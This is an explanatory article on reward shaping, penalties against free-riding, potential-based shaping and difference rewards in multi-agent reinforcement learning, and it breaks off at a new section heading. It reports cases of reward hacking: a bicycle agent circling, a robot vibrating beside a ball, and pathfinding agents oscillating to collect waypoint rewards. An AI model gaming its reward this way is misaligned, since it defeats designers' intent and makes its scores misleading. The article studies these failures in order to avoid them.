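# Reward shaping and penalties against selfish behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning

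## What a shaping penalty is and what counts as a selfish action

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. If every agent has its own reward, the group can do badly even when each agent has learned its own task well. For example, simulated fishing boats that each maximise their catch will empty the sea. One response is reward shaping, in which the designer adds a term to the environment's reward during training. A shaping penalty is a negative term for behaviour the designer wants to discourage.

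### How an agent learns from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training aims to raise the return, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 percent as much as the same reward now.

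Q-learning, one of the standard methods, shows how rewards turn into behaviour. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state, and α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to discover actions it has underrated. Policy-gradient methods, the other large family, adjust the probabilities of actions directly, raising those that led to better returns than expected. In both families, the designer specifies the desired behaviour through r. Subtracting 0.5 from r whenever the agent takes a certain action lowers its estimate for that action,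 so the agent takes it less often.

A Markov game extends this setup to several agents. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a separate reward function for each agent, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions. Each agent often sees only part of the state, such as a window around its position on a grid.

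When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment changes whenever another agent improves its policy, so an estimate that was accurate a thousand episodes ago may now be wrong. The common shortcut is independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. This is simple, but the proof that Q-learning converges for a single agent no longer applies.

With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual reference point is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be good or terrible for the group, and much of the work on shaping tries to get learners out of the terrible ones.

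### Shared rewards, separate rewards and the added term

A selfish action, or defection, is one that gives the agent a higher return and the team a lower return than another available action would. The team's return is the shared reward where there is one, and otherwise the sum of what the agents earn from the environment. The definition does not depend on motive, so an agent that defects only to avoid losing out to defectors still acts selfishly.

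Selfish actions cannot occur in a fully cooperative task. All agents receive the same reward, so no agent can gain at the team's expense, and any harm to the team comes from poor learning. Agents can easily learn poorly because the shared reward doesn't show whose action earned it. An agent may even learn to do little while its teammates earn the reward, which researchers call the lazy agent problem.

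In a mixed-motive task, each agent has its own reward and can gain by defecting. Du and colleagues illustrate this with football. Players who care only about winning will pass to whoever is best placed to score. Once the club pays a bonus for each goal, a player may shoot when a pass would have been better, although the bonus still roughly matches the team's aim. If the opposing team's manager then offers a far larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, the player's financial interest is opposed to the team's aim. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, at least sometimes, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

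Shaping has the same form in both settings. The agent learns from

r̃ᵢ = rᵢ + w fᵢ

where rᵢ is the environment reward of agent i, fᵢ the shaping term and w its weight. For a simple penalty, fᵢ is −1 when the agent takes the penalised action and 0 otherwise, so that w is the size of the fine. Many papers call the added term an intrinsic reward, although it is the designer who supplies it.

Designers add a shaping term to the reward either to speed up learning, for example with small rewards for progress towards a distant goal, or to change which policies are best. In a fully cooperative task the incentives are already right, so changing which policies are best would do harm. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. That guarantee is a drawback when a selfish action benefits an agent whatever the others do, because the bad equilibrium remains, so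 a penalty against such an action has to change the equilibrium.

### A public goods game with five players

In one example game, five players each hold 1 unit and simultaneously decide whether to keep it or put it into a common pot. The game triples the pot and splits it equally among all five, whether or not they contributed. Each contributed unit therefore returns 0.6 to every player, and a player's payoff is 0.6 times the number of contributors, plus 1 if the player kept their unit. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general game of this type, in which players can contribute any fraction of their unit.

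| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from keeping, less a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

If all five players contribute, each gets 3 and the group gets 15. If nobody does, each gets 1 and the group gets 5. If one player free-rides while the other four contribute, the free-rider gets 3.4 and the others get 2.4 each, for a group total of 13. Contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 0.4, because the unit given away returns only 0.6. It also gives each of the other four players 0.6, so the group total rises by 2. These differences are the same whatever the others do, so each player always gets more by keeping the unit, and the only Nash equilibrium is the one in which nobody contributes.

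If a designer subtracts a penalty p from the reward of anyone who keeps the unit, a player with k other contributors gets 1 + 0.6k − p by keeping it and 0.6(k + 1) by contributing. Contributing is better exactly when p exceeds 0.4. At 0.4 the player is indifferent. At 0.5, as in the last column, contributing yields more in every row, and the only equilibrium is full contribution. To deter keeping, the penalty only has to exceed the player's private gain of 0.4, which is well below the 2.4 that the other players lose.

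A penalty that deters every agent does not reduce the group's total reward, because no agent is fined. If all five agents keep their units despite a fine of 0.5 each, the group still earns 5 from the environment, but its total falls to 2.5 after the fines are subtracted. Published results differ on whether they subtract fines, and this can change which of two methods scores higher.

### What the designer has to know

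The designer has to know which action does the harm before imposing the 0.5 penalty. That is obvious in the five-player game but may not be in a richer environment. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents to gather apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster when more of them are nearby, and an area stripped completely stays bare for the rest of the episode. The agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from play for 25 steps. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably, because removing agents had left fewer of them gathering apples. Penalising every use of the beam, which looks like the antisocial act, might well have reduced the group's total reward.

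It also matters whether an agent causes harm by acting or by failing to act. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) distinguish public goods dilemmas, in which an individual gives up reward to provide something everyone shares, from commons dilemmas, in which an individual is tempted to take from a shared stock. The designer can penalise taking from a commons, but in a public goods dilemma there may be no act to penalise, so the designer must decide when an agent should have contributed. If two agents are enough to keep a river clean, penalising every agent that is not cleaning pulls the others away from work that would have earned the group more reward.

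The designer must also know who took the action. Suppose a monitor catches only half of the cases in which a player keeps the unit. The expected fine is then p/2, so p has to exceed 0.8. If the monitor also wrongly fines one contributor in ten, the deterrent is p times the difference between the two rates, or 0.4p. The penalty p then has to exceed 1, and even players who always contribute lose more than 0.1 on average.

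Last, the penalty must fit the scale of the rewards. If every payoff in the game were ten times larger, the dilemma would be the same, but contributing would lower an agent's own payoff by 4, and a penalty of 0.5 would be too small to change its choice. Adding a constant to every payoff would leave the threshold at 0.4, since only differences between payoffs count. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, show the problem in learning agents. In a two-player game, a method in which agents learn how much reward to give one another produced high cooperation under the original payoffs but degraded when the payoffs changed, although the temptation to defect had the same structure. A method that penalises unequal earnings needed careful tuning and failed under both sets of payoffs. The researchers use the comparison to promote their own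 competing method, so its exact margins deserve some caution, but the sensitivity to scale follows from the arithmetic. They list worn sensors, revised specifications and shifting market demand among the things that could change reward scales during training.

The penalty needed can also depend on group size. If contributions are still tripled and shared equally among n players, a player loses 1 − 3/n for each unit contributed, which is 0 with three players, 0.4 with five and 0.7 with ten. A penalty tuned on a small group may therefore be too weak for a larger one. Willis and colleagues saw a comparable effect in Commons Harvest, another apple-gathering game, when they added players one at a time during training. All five training runs kept good results for the group with two to four players, but performance collapsed with five to seven as the agents stripped the patches bare. The researchers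 attribute the collapse to each agent bearing less of the harm from overharvesting as the group grows.

### Fear, greed and the Schelling diagram

Social dilemmas differ in why defection pays, and the reason affects what a penalty has to do. The classic cases are games for two players who each cooperate or defect once. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, describe them with four payoffs: R for each player when both cooperate, P for each when both defect, T for a player who defects against a cooperator, and S for the cooperator in that case. The game is a social dilemma if

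- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) measures greed, the incentive to exploit a cooperator, as T − R, and fear, the incentive to protect oneself against a defector by defecting, as P − S. The three standard games have the following values, using payoffs from Leibo and colleagues.

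| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A fixed penalty on defection makes cooperation the better choice against any partner once it exceeds the larger of the two gains from defecting, one against a cooperator and the other against a defector. That larger gain is 1 in all three games, but the games still need different treatment. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so a player who expects its partner to cooperate has no reason to defect. Help with learning may be enough for two agents to reach mutual cooperation. Such help is not enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player gains more by defecting whether or not its partner cooperates.

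Few real dilemmas consist of a single choice. In a sequential social dilemma, agents act over many steps, and they cooperate or defect through whole policies. R, P, S and T become the returns that agents can expect from pairs of policies, and the game is a dilemma if these returns satisfy the same inequalities. Someone must first decide which policies count as cooperating and which as defecting. In Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples and can knock each other out with a beam, Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness by how often an agent used the beam. A policy is cooperative if such a measure falls below one threshold and defecting if it rises above another; policies in between count as neither. Defining selfishness over policies is awkward for the designer, who usually has to penalise single actions even though the selfishness lies in a pattern of them.

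A table of payoffs becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so researchers use a diagram from economics instead. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) studied choices between two options where each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. He opened with a *Newsweek* report on why ice hockey players didn't wear helmets even after one of them had a severe head injury. Some players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. According to the report, players would adopt helmets only if they feared injury or a rule required them.

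A Schelling diagram plots a player's payoff against the number of other players who cooperate. One curve, C(k), gives the payoff from cooperating when k others do so, and the other, D(k), gives the payoff from defecting. The player does better by defecting wherever D lies above C. In this notation, the conditions of Hughes and colleagues for N players are that C(N − 1) exceeds both D(0) and C(0), and that D lies above C at the left end of the diagram (fear), at the right end (greed), or at both. Their printed inequalities for fear and greed count the player among the cooperators on only one side of each inequality, which would make even the Stag Hunt a game of greed, but their plotted curves show the correct comparison. Willis and colleagues also require the sum of all returns to rise when an agent switches from defecting to cooperating, which matches the definition of a selfish action more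 closely.

The five-player game meets all of these conditions. Its diagram has two parallel lines that rise by 0.6 for each additional contributor. The D line is always 0.4 above the C line, so fear and greed are equally strong. A fixed penalty lowers the entire D line by the same amount. In games where the gap between the curves varies, the penalty must exceed the widest gap for cooperation to give the higher payoff whatever the others do.

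The diagram also shows what happens when the designer cannot tell who kept the unit and fines all five players 0.5 whenever the pot falls short. If the four others contribute, a player who keeps the unit now gets 2.9 instead of 3.4, which is less than the 3.0 from contributing, so the fine removes the greed incentive. If three or fewer others contribute, everyone is fined anyway and keeping still pays 0.4 more, so the fear incentive remains. Full contribution is now an equilibrium, but so is universal keeping, and agents that start out selfish have no individual incentive to switch.

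In a complex game nobody can calculate the curves, so researchers estimate them by simulation. Hughes and colleagues produced cooperators and defectors by changing the rules for some agents. In one game they barred cooperators from picking apples in areas where few were left, and in another they removed defectors' ability to clean a polluted water supply. The resulting diagram describes only the policies used to make it, and it can change as the agents learn. It also doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Leibo and colleagues found that Gathering and a hunting game, Wolfpack, both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same factor promoted cooperation in Gathering and discouraged it in Wolfpack. A penalty that looks large enough on the diagram therefore still has to be tested in training.

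### Measuring the result for the group

To judge whether a penalty has worked, researchers need a measure of how the group is doing. The most common one is the collective return, the sum of what all agents earn over an episode. Some papers divide it by the number of agents or of time steps, so figures from different papers are not directly comparable. Perolat and colleagues set three further measures beside it. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality:

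E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the return of agent i and N the number of agents. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards. In an episode of 1,000 steps, steady earnings give a value of about 500, and earnings that stop halfway give about 250. Peace counts how many agents, on average, are in play and not knocked out by the beam.

Equality is not a sufficient measure on its own. In the five-player game, it is 1 both when everyone contributes and when nobody does, although the group earns three times as much when everyone contributes. With one free-rider, it is about 0.94. The formula also requires a positive total, and heavy fines can push the total to zero or below, which makes the result meaningless.

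The collective return also doesn't show how agents achieve it. In the apple-gathering experiment, agents wandering at random early in training earned a total close to the highest they ever reached. From about episode 900, they harvested so efficiently that they exhausted the stock, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. The total recovered after about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level, but the peace measure had fallen steadily because the recovery depended on agents knocking one another out of the game. Perolat and colleagues also found greater inequality on maps with walled regions, where one agent could shut the others out of a territory.

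Different measures can also rank methods differently. *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020) compared learning algorithms on a water-management problem. When all agents cooperated, NeurComm achieved a higher group total and better sustainability than the other algorithms with communication between agents, but a less equal distribution. Which result is better depends on what the designer wants. Du and colleagues also mention a measure based on the philosopher John Rawls, the return of the worst-off agent. In the five-player game, a single free-rider lowers this measure from 3 to 2.4, a fall of a fifth, while the collective return falls only from 15 to 13.

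## Potential-based shaping, which leaves the equilibria unchanged

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it extra reward for moving towards the goal, and it learned to ride in small circles. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes this case alongside that of a soccer-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. The bicycle agent lost no reward for moving away from the goal, so each circle added to its total. If each metre towards the goal earns 1 point, for example, a circle that takes the bicycle 5 metres closer and then 5 metres back earns 5 points.

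### Why the added rewards cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proposed a shaping term that makes such loops worthless. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, for instance minus the distance to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. Without discounting, the circling bicycle earns 5 points on the way in and pays 5 on the way out. With discounting, the cancellation appears when one adds up the terms along a path of n steps:

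F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃) + …

= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

= γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as long as the potential is bounded. If the episode ends, the designer removes this term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. The shaping total is then −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, and adding the same number to every policy's return does not change which policy is best.

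An agent can still earn positive shaping reward on single steps without moving closer to the goal. Suppose that the potential is minus the distance to the goal, γ is 0.99 and the agent stands still 10 metres away. It earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. Over an endless task, these rewards have a discounted total of 10, the same shaping total that an agent collects by going straight to the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a survey without experiments of its own, corrects a common misstatement on this point by explaining that steps around a loop may earn positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

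### The theorem for several agents

Ng, Harada and Russell proved their result for a single agent. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended it to Markov games by showing that potential-based shaping is sufficient to keep the Nash equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved sufficiency by another route and added a claim of necessity:

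- Sufficiency: if every player's shaping term has the form Fᵢ(s, s′) = γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s), with zero potential in terminal states, the shaped game and the original game have the same Nash equilibria.
- Necessity: if the shaping terms do not have this form, there may be transition probabilities and rewards for which an equilibrium of the shaped game is not an equilibrium of the original.

The proof of sufficiency starts from the action value Qᵢ(s, a). This is the return player i can expect if the players take the joint action a in state s and then follow their equilibrium policies. It equals the expected value of Rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′), where Rᵢ is the player's reward and Vᵢ(s′) the value of the next state. Subtracting Φᵢ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦᵢ(s′) on the right, gives

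Qᵢ(s, a) − Φᵢ(s) = E[Rᵢ + γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s) + γ(Vᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s′))]

The two potentials after Rᵢ are the shaping term. The equation therefore has the form of an action-value equation for the shaped game, in which every action value is lower by Φᵢ(s). Since Φᵢ(s) does not depend on the action, the ranking of a player's actions in each state stays the same. A player can gain by deviating after shaping if and only if they could before.

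The argument also holds when players have different potentials. A player without shaping has a potential of zero everywhere, so the equilibria stay the same however many agents receive the shaping term. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same conclusion.

To show that only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the equilibria, Lu and colleagues constructed a game with three states in which only player 1's choice matters. From the first state, player 1 can go to the third directly or by way of the second. A potential-based term would add the same discounted reward to both routes, but suppose that the shaping term adds Δ more to the detour. If the original game gives Δ/2 for the direct route and nothing for the detour, player 1 does better by going directly. In the shaped game, the detour is better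 by Δ/2, so the equilibrium has changed.

Under the necessity claim, only potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged in every game, but other forms can do so in particular games. In the five-player public goods game, a plain penalty of 0.3 for keeping one's unit is not potential-based, yet it leaves the equilibrium unchanged because a player still gains 0.1 by keeping the unit.

### A penalty that comes back as a refund

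To penalise free-riding and keep the guarantee, a designer could try writing the earlier penalty of 0.5 as a potential. The designer first splits the public goods game into two steps. The players choose in the first step, and in the second they receive their payoffs and the game ends. Between the steps, the state records who kept their unit. Player i has a potential of −0.5 if it kept its unit and 0 otherwise, and all potentials are 0 in the final state.

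Without discounting, a player who keeps its unit loses 0.5 in the first step and gets 0.5 back in the second. If the other four contribute, it still ends with 3.4, against 3.0 for contributing. The loss and gain also cancel with discounting, because the player loses 0.5γ in the first step and the 0.5 it gets back one step later is worth 0.5γ when it makes its choice. If the task never ends and the player stays in the low-potential state, it instead gets back a stream of small rewards whose discounted total is also 0.5γ.

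The designer could leave the potential at −0.5 in the final state, so that the agent never gets the penalty back. Contributing would then be the better choice, but the shaping term would be a plain penalty again, without the guarantee that the equilibria stay the same. No other potential can keep that guarantee and make full contribution an equilibrium, because full contribution is not an equilibrium of the original game. A penalty that removes the dilemma must therefore change the equilibria, and the designer then has to show by other means that the new ones are as intended.

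Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the five players meet repeatedly and can see what the others did. Suppose each contributes until someone keeps a unit, then keeps its own unit forever. A player who defects against this policy gets 3.4 once and 1 per round afterwards, instead of 3 per round, so cooperation is an equilibrium whenever γ is at least 1/6. Permanent free-riding is also an equilibrium. Potential-based shaping preserves both, and it can influence which one the agents learn.

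### Faster learning and the choice between equilibria

Wiewiora (2003) showed that a Q-learning agent that starts with all its estimates at zero and receives shaping from a fixed potential Φ behaves like an unshaped agent whose estimates for each state start at Φ(s). The two sets of estimates differ by Φ(s) throughout training, but the agents choose the same actions if they usually take the highest-valued action and otherwise pick at random. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence to neural networks or to rules that depend on the absolute level of the estimates.

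A good potential is thus a good first guess at the value of each state. Lu and colleagues show that if Φᵢ equals the player's equilibrium value function, the action value in the shaped game reduces to the expected immediate reward, so the agent can compare actions by looking one step ahead. Designers do not know the value function before solving the game, so they approximate it. When a game has several equilibria, each can have its own value function, and a designer who approximates one of these functions also favours the corresponding equilibrium.

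The Stag Hunt shows how this works. Two hunters start at a camp. Each walks either to a wood with a stag or to a field with hares, and both collect their payoffs one step later. If both go to the wood, each gets 4. If they split up, the one in the wood gets 0 and the one in the field gets 3. If both go to the field, each gets 1. It is an equilibrium for both to go to the wood, and also for both to go to the field. Early in training the hunters choose at random, so the average payoff is (4 + 0)/2 = 2 in the wood and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 in the field, and the equilibrium they drift towards depends on chance.

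If each hunter has a potential of 1 in the wood and 0 elsewhere, then, ignoring discounting, walking to the wood adds 1 to its reward at once and subtracts 1 when the episode ends. A Q-learning hunter learns about the bonus on its first visit, but the later penalty affects its estimate for walking to the wood only after it has learned the value of being there. In the meantime, it goes to the wood more often. If both hunters go there 70 percent of the time, the average reward is 2.8 in the wood and 2.4 in the field, so the wood is now the better choice even without the bonus.

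A potential of 1 for the field would push the hunters towards the equilibrium in which each gets 1. The theorem covers both potentials, so it doesn't prevent a designer from choosing a bad one. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always earns a higher reward, a push towards cooperation would not last.

Experiments support the claim that potential-based shaping speeds up learning in some tasks. In *Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2021) tested potentials based on agents' positions relative to one another and to landmarks. They used three tasks with infrequent rewards in Particle World, a simulated environment. Agents trained with these potentials completed the tasks sooner and earned more reward than agents trained on the infrequent rewards alone, or with a method that spreads the reward evenly over the path leading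 to it. Designers also combine potentials with difference rewards, which are based on each agent's own effect on the team's result. But Bahrpeyma cites work by Gupta and colleagues (2023) that identified settings where potential-based shaping substantially impaired performance.

### Conditions that practice often violates

The most easily overlooked condition concerns the end of the episode. Forbes and colleagues write the shaped return of an N-step episode as the original return plus γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change its starting state but can influence its final one, so a non-zero final potential gives it a reason to favour some final states over others. Grześ (2017) restored the guarantee by setting the potential to zero at the last step, whatever the state, which also works when episodes differ in length. If a neural network learns the potential during training, the designer has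 to explicitly set the final potential to zero.

The shaping term must also use the same discount factor as the agent. Suppose the designer leaves out γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent discounts at 0.99. If the agent is fined 0.5 and refunded ten steps later, the refund is worth only about 0.45 at the time of the fine, which leaves a net fine of about 0.05. This net fine grows with the delay, and it turns a potential meant only to speed up learning into a permanent incentive.

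The proof relies on a shift that is the same for every action, so potentials that depend on actions need further care. Xiao and colleagues use potentials that depend on all agents' observations and actions. One version of their method must correct for this by adding the potential back in the policy update, while another compares the current potential with the previous one and needs no correction. Their convergence proof assumes that value estimates are linear in a fixed set of features, which is not true of deep networks.

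Finally, the theorem applies only to equilibria, and agents may not reach one. Training may end too early, or the agents may keep adapting to one another without settling. Bahrpeyma reports an experiment by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to the potential measurably changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning, although such a shift makes no difference in the idealised theory. Two shaped games with identical equilibria can therefore produce agents that behave differently at the end of training.

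### Potentials and rewards that change during training

A fixed potential requires the designer to know in advance which states are promising. Much recent work estimates the potential during training, so it changes as the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that the equilibria stay the same if the shaping term is γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent visits s and s′. The potential used for a state when the agent leaves it must be the one used when the agent arrived, so that the terms cancel along the path as before. However, this kind of shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing the agents' initial value estimates.

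*MARS-RA* (2026) uses this form for cooperating embodied agents, with a potential that is computed from scores for their contributions and changes with those scores. It also cites a result that does not hold in general, by Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), that designers can safely convert any reward into a changing potential. Forbes and colleagues explain that Behboudian and colleagues (2022) proved the conversion protects the best choice only for the first action of a path, and that later actions may be suboptimal under the original reward. The invariance claim in *MARS-RA* can therefore rest only on Devlin and Kudenko's result.

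Many deep learning methods save past transitions and train on them repeatedly, which creates another problem when the potentials change. Suppose that an agent moved from a state with potential 1 to a state with potential 2, and that both potentials have since doubled. Ignoring discounting, the shaping reward was originally 1 and would be 2 under the new potentials. A program that updates only the arrival state's potential computes 4 − 1 = 3, and no other term on the path cancels the excess. Updating both potentials gives a valid shaping reward for the current potentials, but the agent then trains on a sequence of changing problems. Storing the original values keeps the history correct, but the agent still learns from a mixture of old and new potentials.

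Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which storage method works best, but gathered the survey's literature by following citations rather than by a systematic search. Bahrpeyma also declines to confirm a guarantee claimed by Müller and Kudenko (2026), who learn a potential from the preferences of a model that processes images and text. They recompute stored rewards whenever the potential changes, but they do not make clear whether they update both potentials.

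*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the reward altogether. The method samples pairs of 16-step path segments and ranks them by the environment reward. It then trains a neural network to give each observation and action a reward that reproduces the ranking. The agents train on this learned reward while the network continues to update. Abboud and Gal prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same if the environment is deterministic and the new reward ranks every path exactly as the old one does, given the other agents' policies.

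These conditions are hard to meet. Training encourages the rankings to agree but does not guarantee it, and the proof assumes that the other agents' choices are deterministic, whereas the trained agents choose actions at random from a learned distribution. When choices are random, preserving the order of outcomes is not enough to preserve an agent's best choice. In the Stag Hunt, lowering the payoff for a shared stag from 4 to 3.1 leaves each hunter's ranking of the four outcomes unchanged, but it raises the probability of the partner going to the wood at which a hunter does better by going there too from 50 percent to about 91 percent.

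Abboud and Gal tested the method on a pathfinding task. Groups of 8, 16 or 32 agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles on 30 percent of the cells, and each agent received a new goal whenever it reached the old one. An agent earned a reward of 0.01 for each waypoint it entered along a planned path, but the environment delivered these rewards only every 20 steps. One baseline had no shaping, and the other used a potential based on Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical moves to the goal if there were no obstacles. The table gives the mean reward accumulated by the end of training over ten runs with independent PPO, a policy-gradient method in which each agent learns from its own observations.

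| Agents | No shaping | Distance potential | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

With 16 agents and rewards given every 30 steps, the totals were 763 without shaping, 905 with the distance potential and 1,800 with ARMS. ARMS had no advantage when every reward was given immediately. The distance potential is also a weak baseline on this map, because it penalises detours around obstacles. A potential based on planned path length would have been a harder test for ARMS.

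The larger problem is that agents can raise these totals without reaching their goals. In these runs the agents trained with ARMS hardly ever reached their goals. A group of 16 averaged 0.002 goals per step, or about one goal in every two episodes of 256 steps. Abboud and Gal found that agents could collect the waypoint reward on every other step by moving back and forth. This is the same behaviour as the bicycle riding in circles, but here the fault lies in the environment reward itself, which rewards entering a waypoint and has no penalty for leaving it. A learned reward that reproduced its ranking perfectly would have the same fault.

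Raising the coefficient that encourages exploration from 0.023 to 0.35 made the agents' experience more varied and weakened the habit. The group of 16 then reached about 8 goals per episode and the group of 32 about 30, roughly one per agent. On 50 maps not seen in training, groups of 32 trained at the higher setting had 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, 6.6 with the distance potential and 7.8 without shaping. Abboud and Gal conclude that ARMS also completes more tasks than the baseline, but they tabulate goal counts only for ARMS.

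## Difference rewards, which charge each agent for its effect on the team

A designer who owns all the agents, such as a fleet of warehouse robots, can give each one whatever reward makes the team do best. The simplest choice is to give every agent the team reward, G. In the five-player public goods game, G is the group total, 5 plus 2 for each contributor. Contributing now raises a player's reward by 2 instead of lowering it by 0.4, which removes the dilemma. But each player's reward also depends on what the other four did, which makes the effect of its own choice hard to detect.

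### Why a shared reward teaches slowly

Suppose that all players start by contributing at random half the time. A player who compares its rewards after contributing and after keeping is trying to detect a difference of 2, while the choices of the other four make the total vary with a standard deviation of 2. In a group of 100, each contribution still adds 2, but the choices of the other 99 produce a standard deviation of about 10. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5, a player needs about 32 trials of each action in the group of five and about 800 in the group of 100.

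A shared reward can also lead to the lazy agent problem, which Sunehag and colleagues (2017) described after training pairs of agents on small grid tasks. When a single learner controlled both agents, it could settle on a policy in which one was active and the other did little. Once one agent has learned something useful, exploration by the second tends to interfere with the first and lower the team reward, so the learner comes to avoid that exploration. Their remedy, value decomposition, trains a separate value estimate for each agent so that the estimates add up to the team's value. This suits the public goods game, where the total is a sum of one term per player. The sum is only an approximation when the value of one agent's action depends on what another does.

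### Subtracting what the team would have earned anyway

A difference reward removes much of the noise by subtracting what the team would have earned if the agent had taken some default action:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here a is the combination of all agents' actions, a₋ᵢ the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ the default the designer chooses for agent i, which may be to take no part. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer call this the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees how his town would have turned out without him.

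The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action. If the agent changes its action while the others keep theirs, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount, so the agent can raise its own reward only by raising the team's. Wolpert and Tumer point out that this holds for any subtracted term that does not depend on the agent's action, so the designer can look for the one that cancels the most noise.

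In the public goods game with keeping as the default, a player gets 2 for contributing and 0 for keeping, whatever the others do, so one trial of each action is enough to show which is better. Compared with the player's own payoff, the difference reward gives contributing an extra 2.4, which is what a contribution brings to the other four players. If the default is to contribute, the rewards become 0 for contributing and −2 for keeping, which amounts to a fine of 2 for free-riding.

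So an idle agent is no longer rewarded for its teammates' work. But the discouragement that Sunehag and colleagues described can remain, because an unskilled agent gets a negative difference reward for trying if its attempts get in the way.

The agents' difference rewards need not add up to what the team earns. Suppose that moving a crate earns 10 and takes two robots, each of which spends 1 on energy when it pushes. If both push, the team gets 8. If only one had pushed, the team would have got −1, so each robot's difference reward is 9 and the two add up to 18. This does no harm, because the rewards are only numbers in a training program. But a robot that pushes alone gets −1, so if both are idle, neither has a reason to start pushing. The plain team reward has the same problem, since neither robot can raise G without the other.

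### A penalty for crowding

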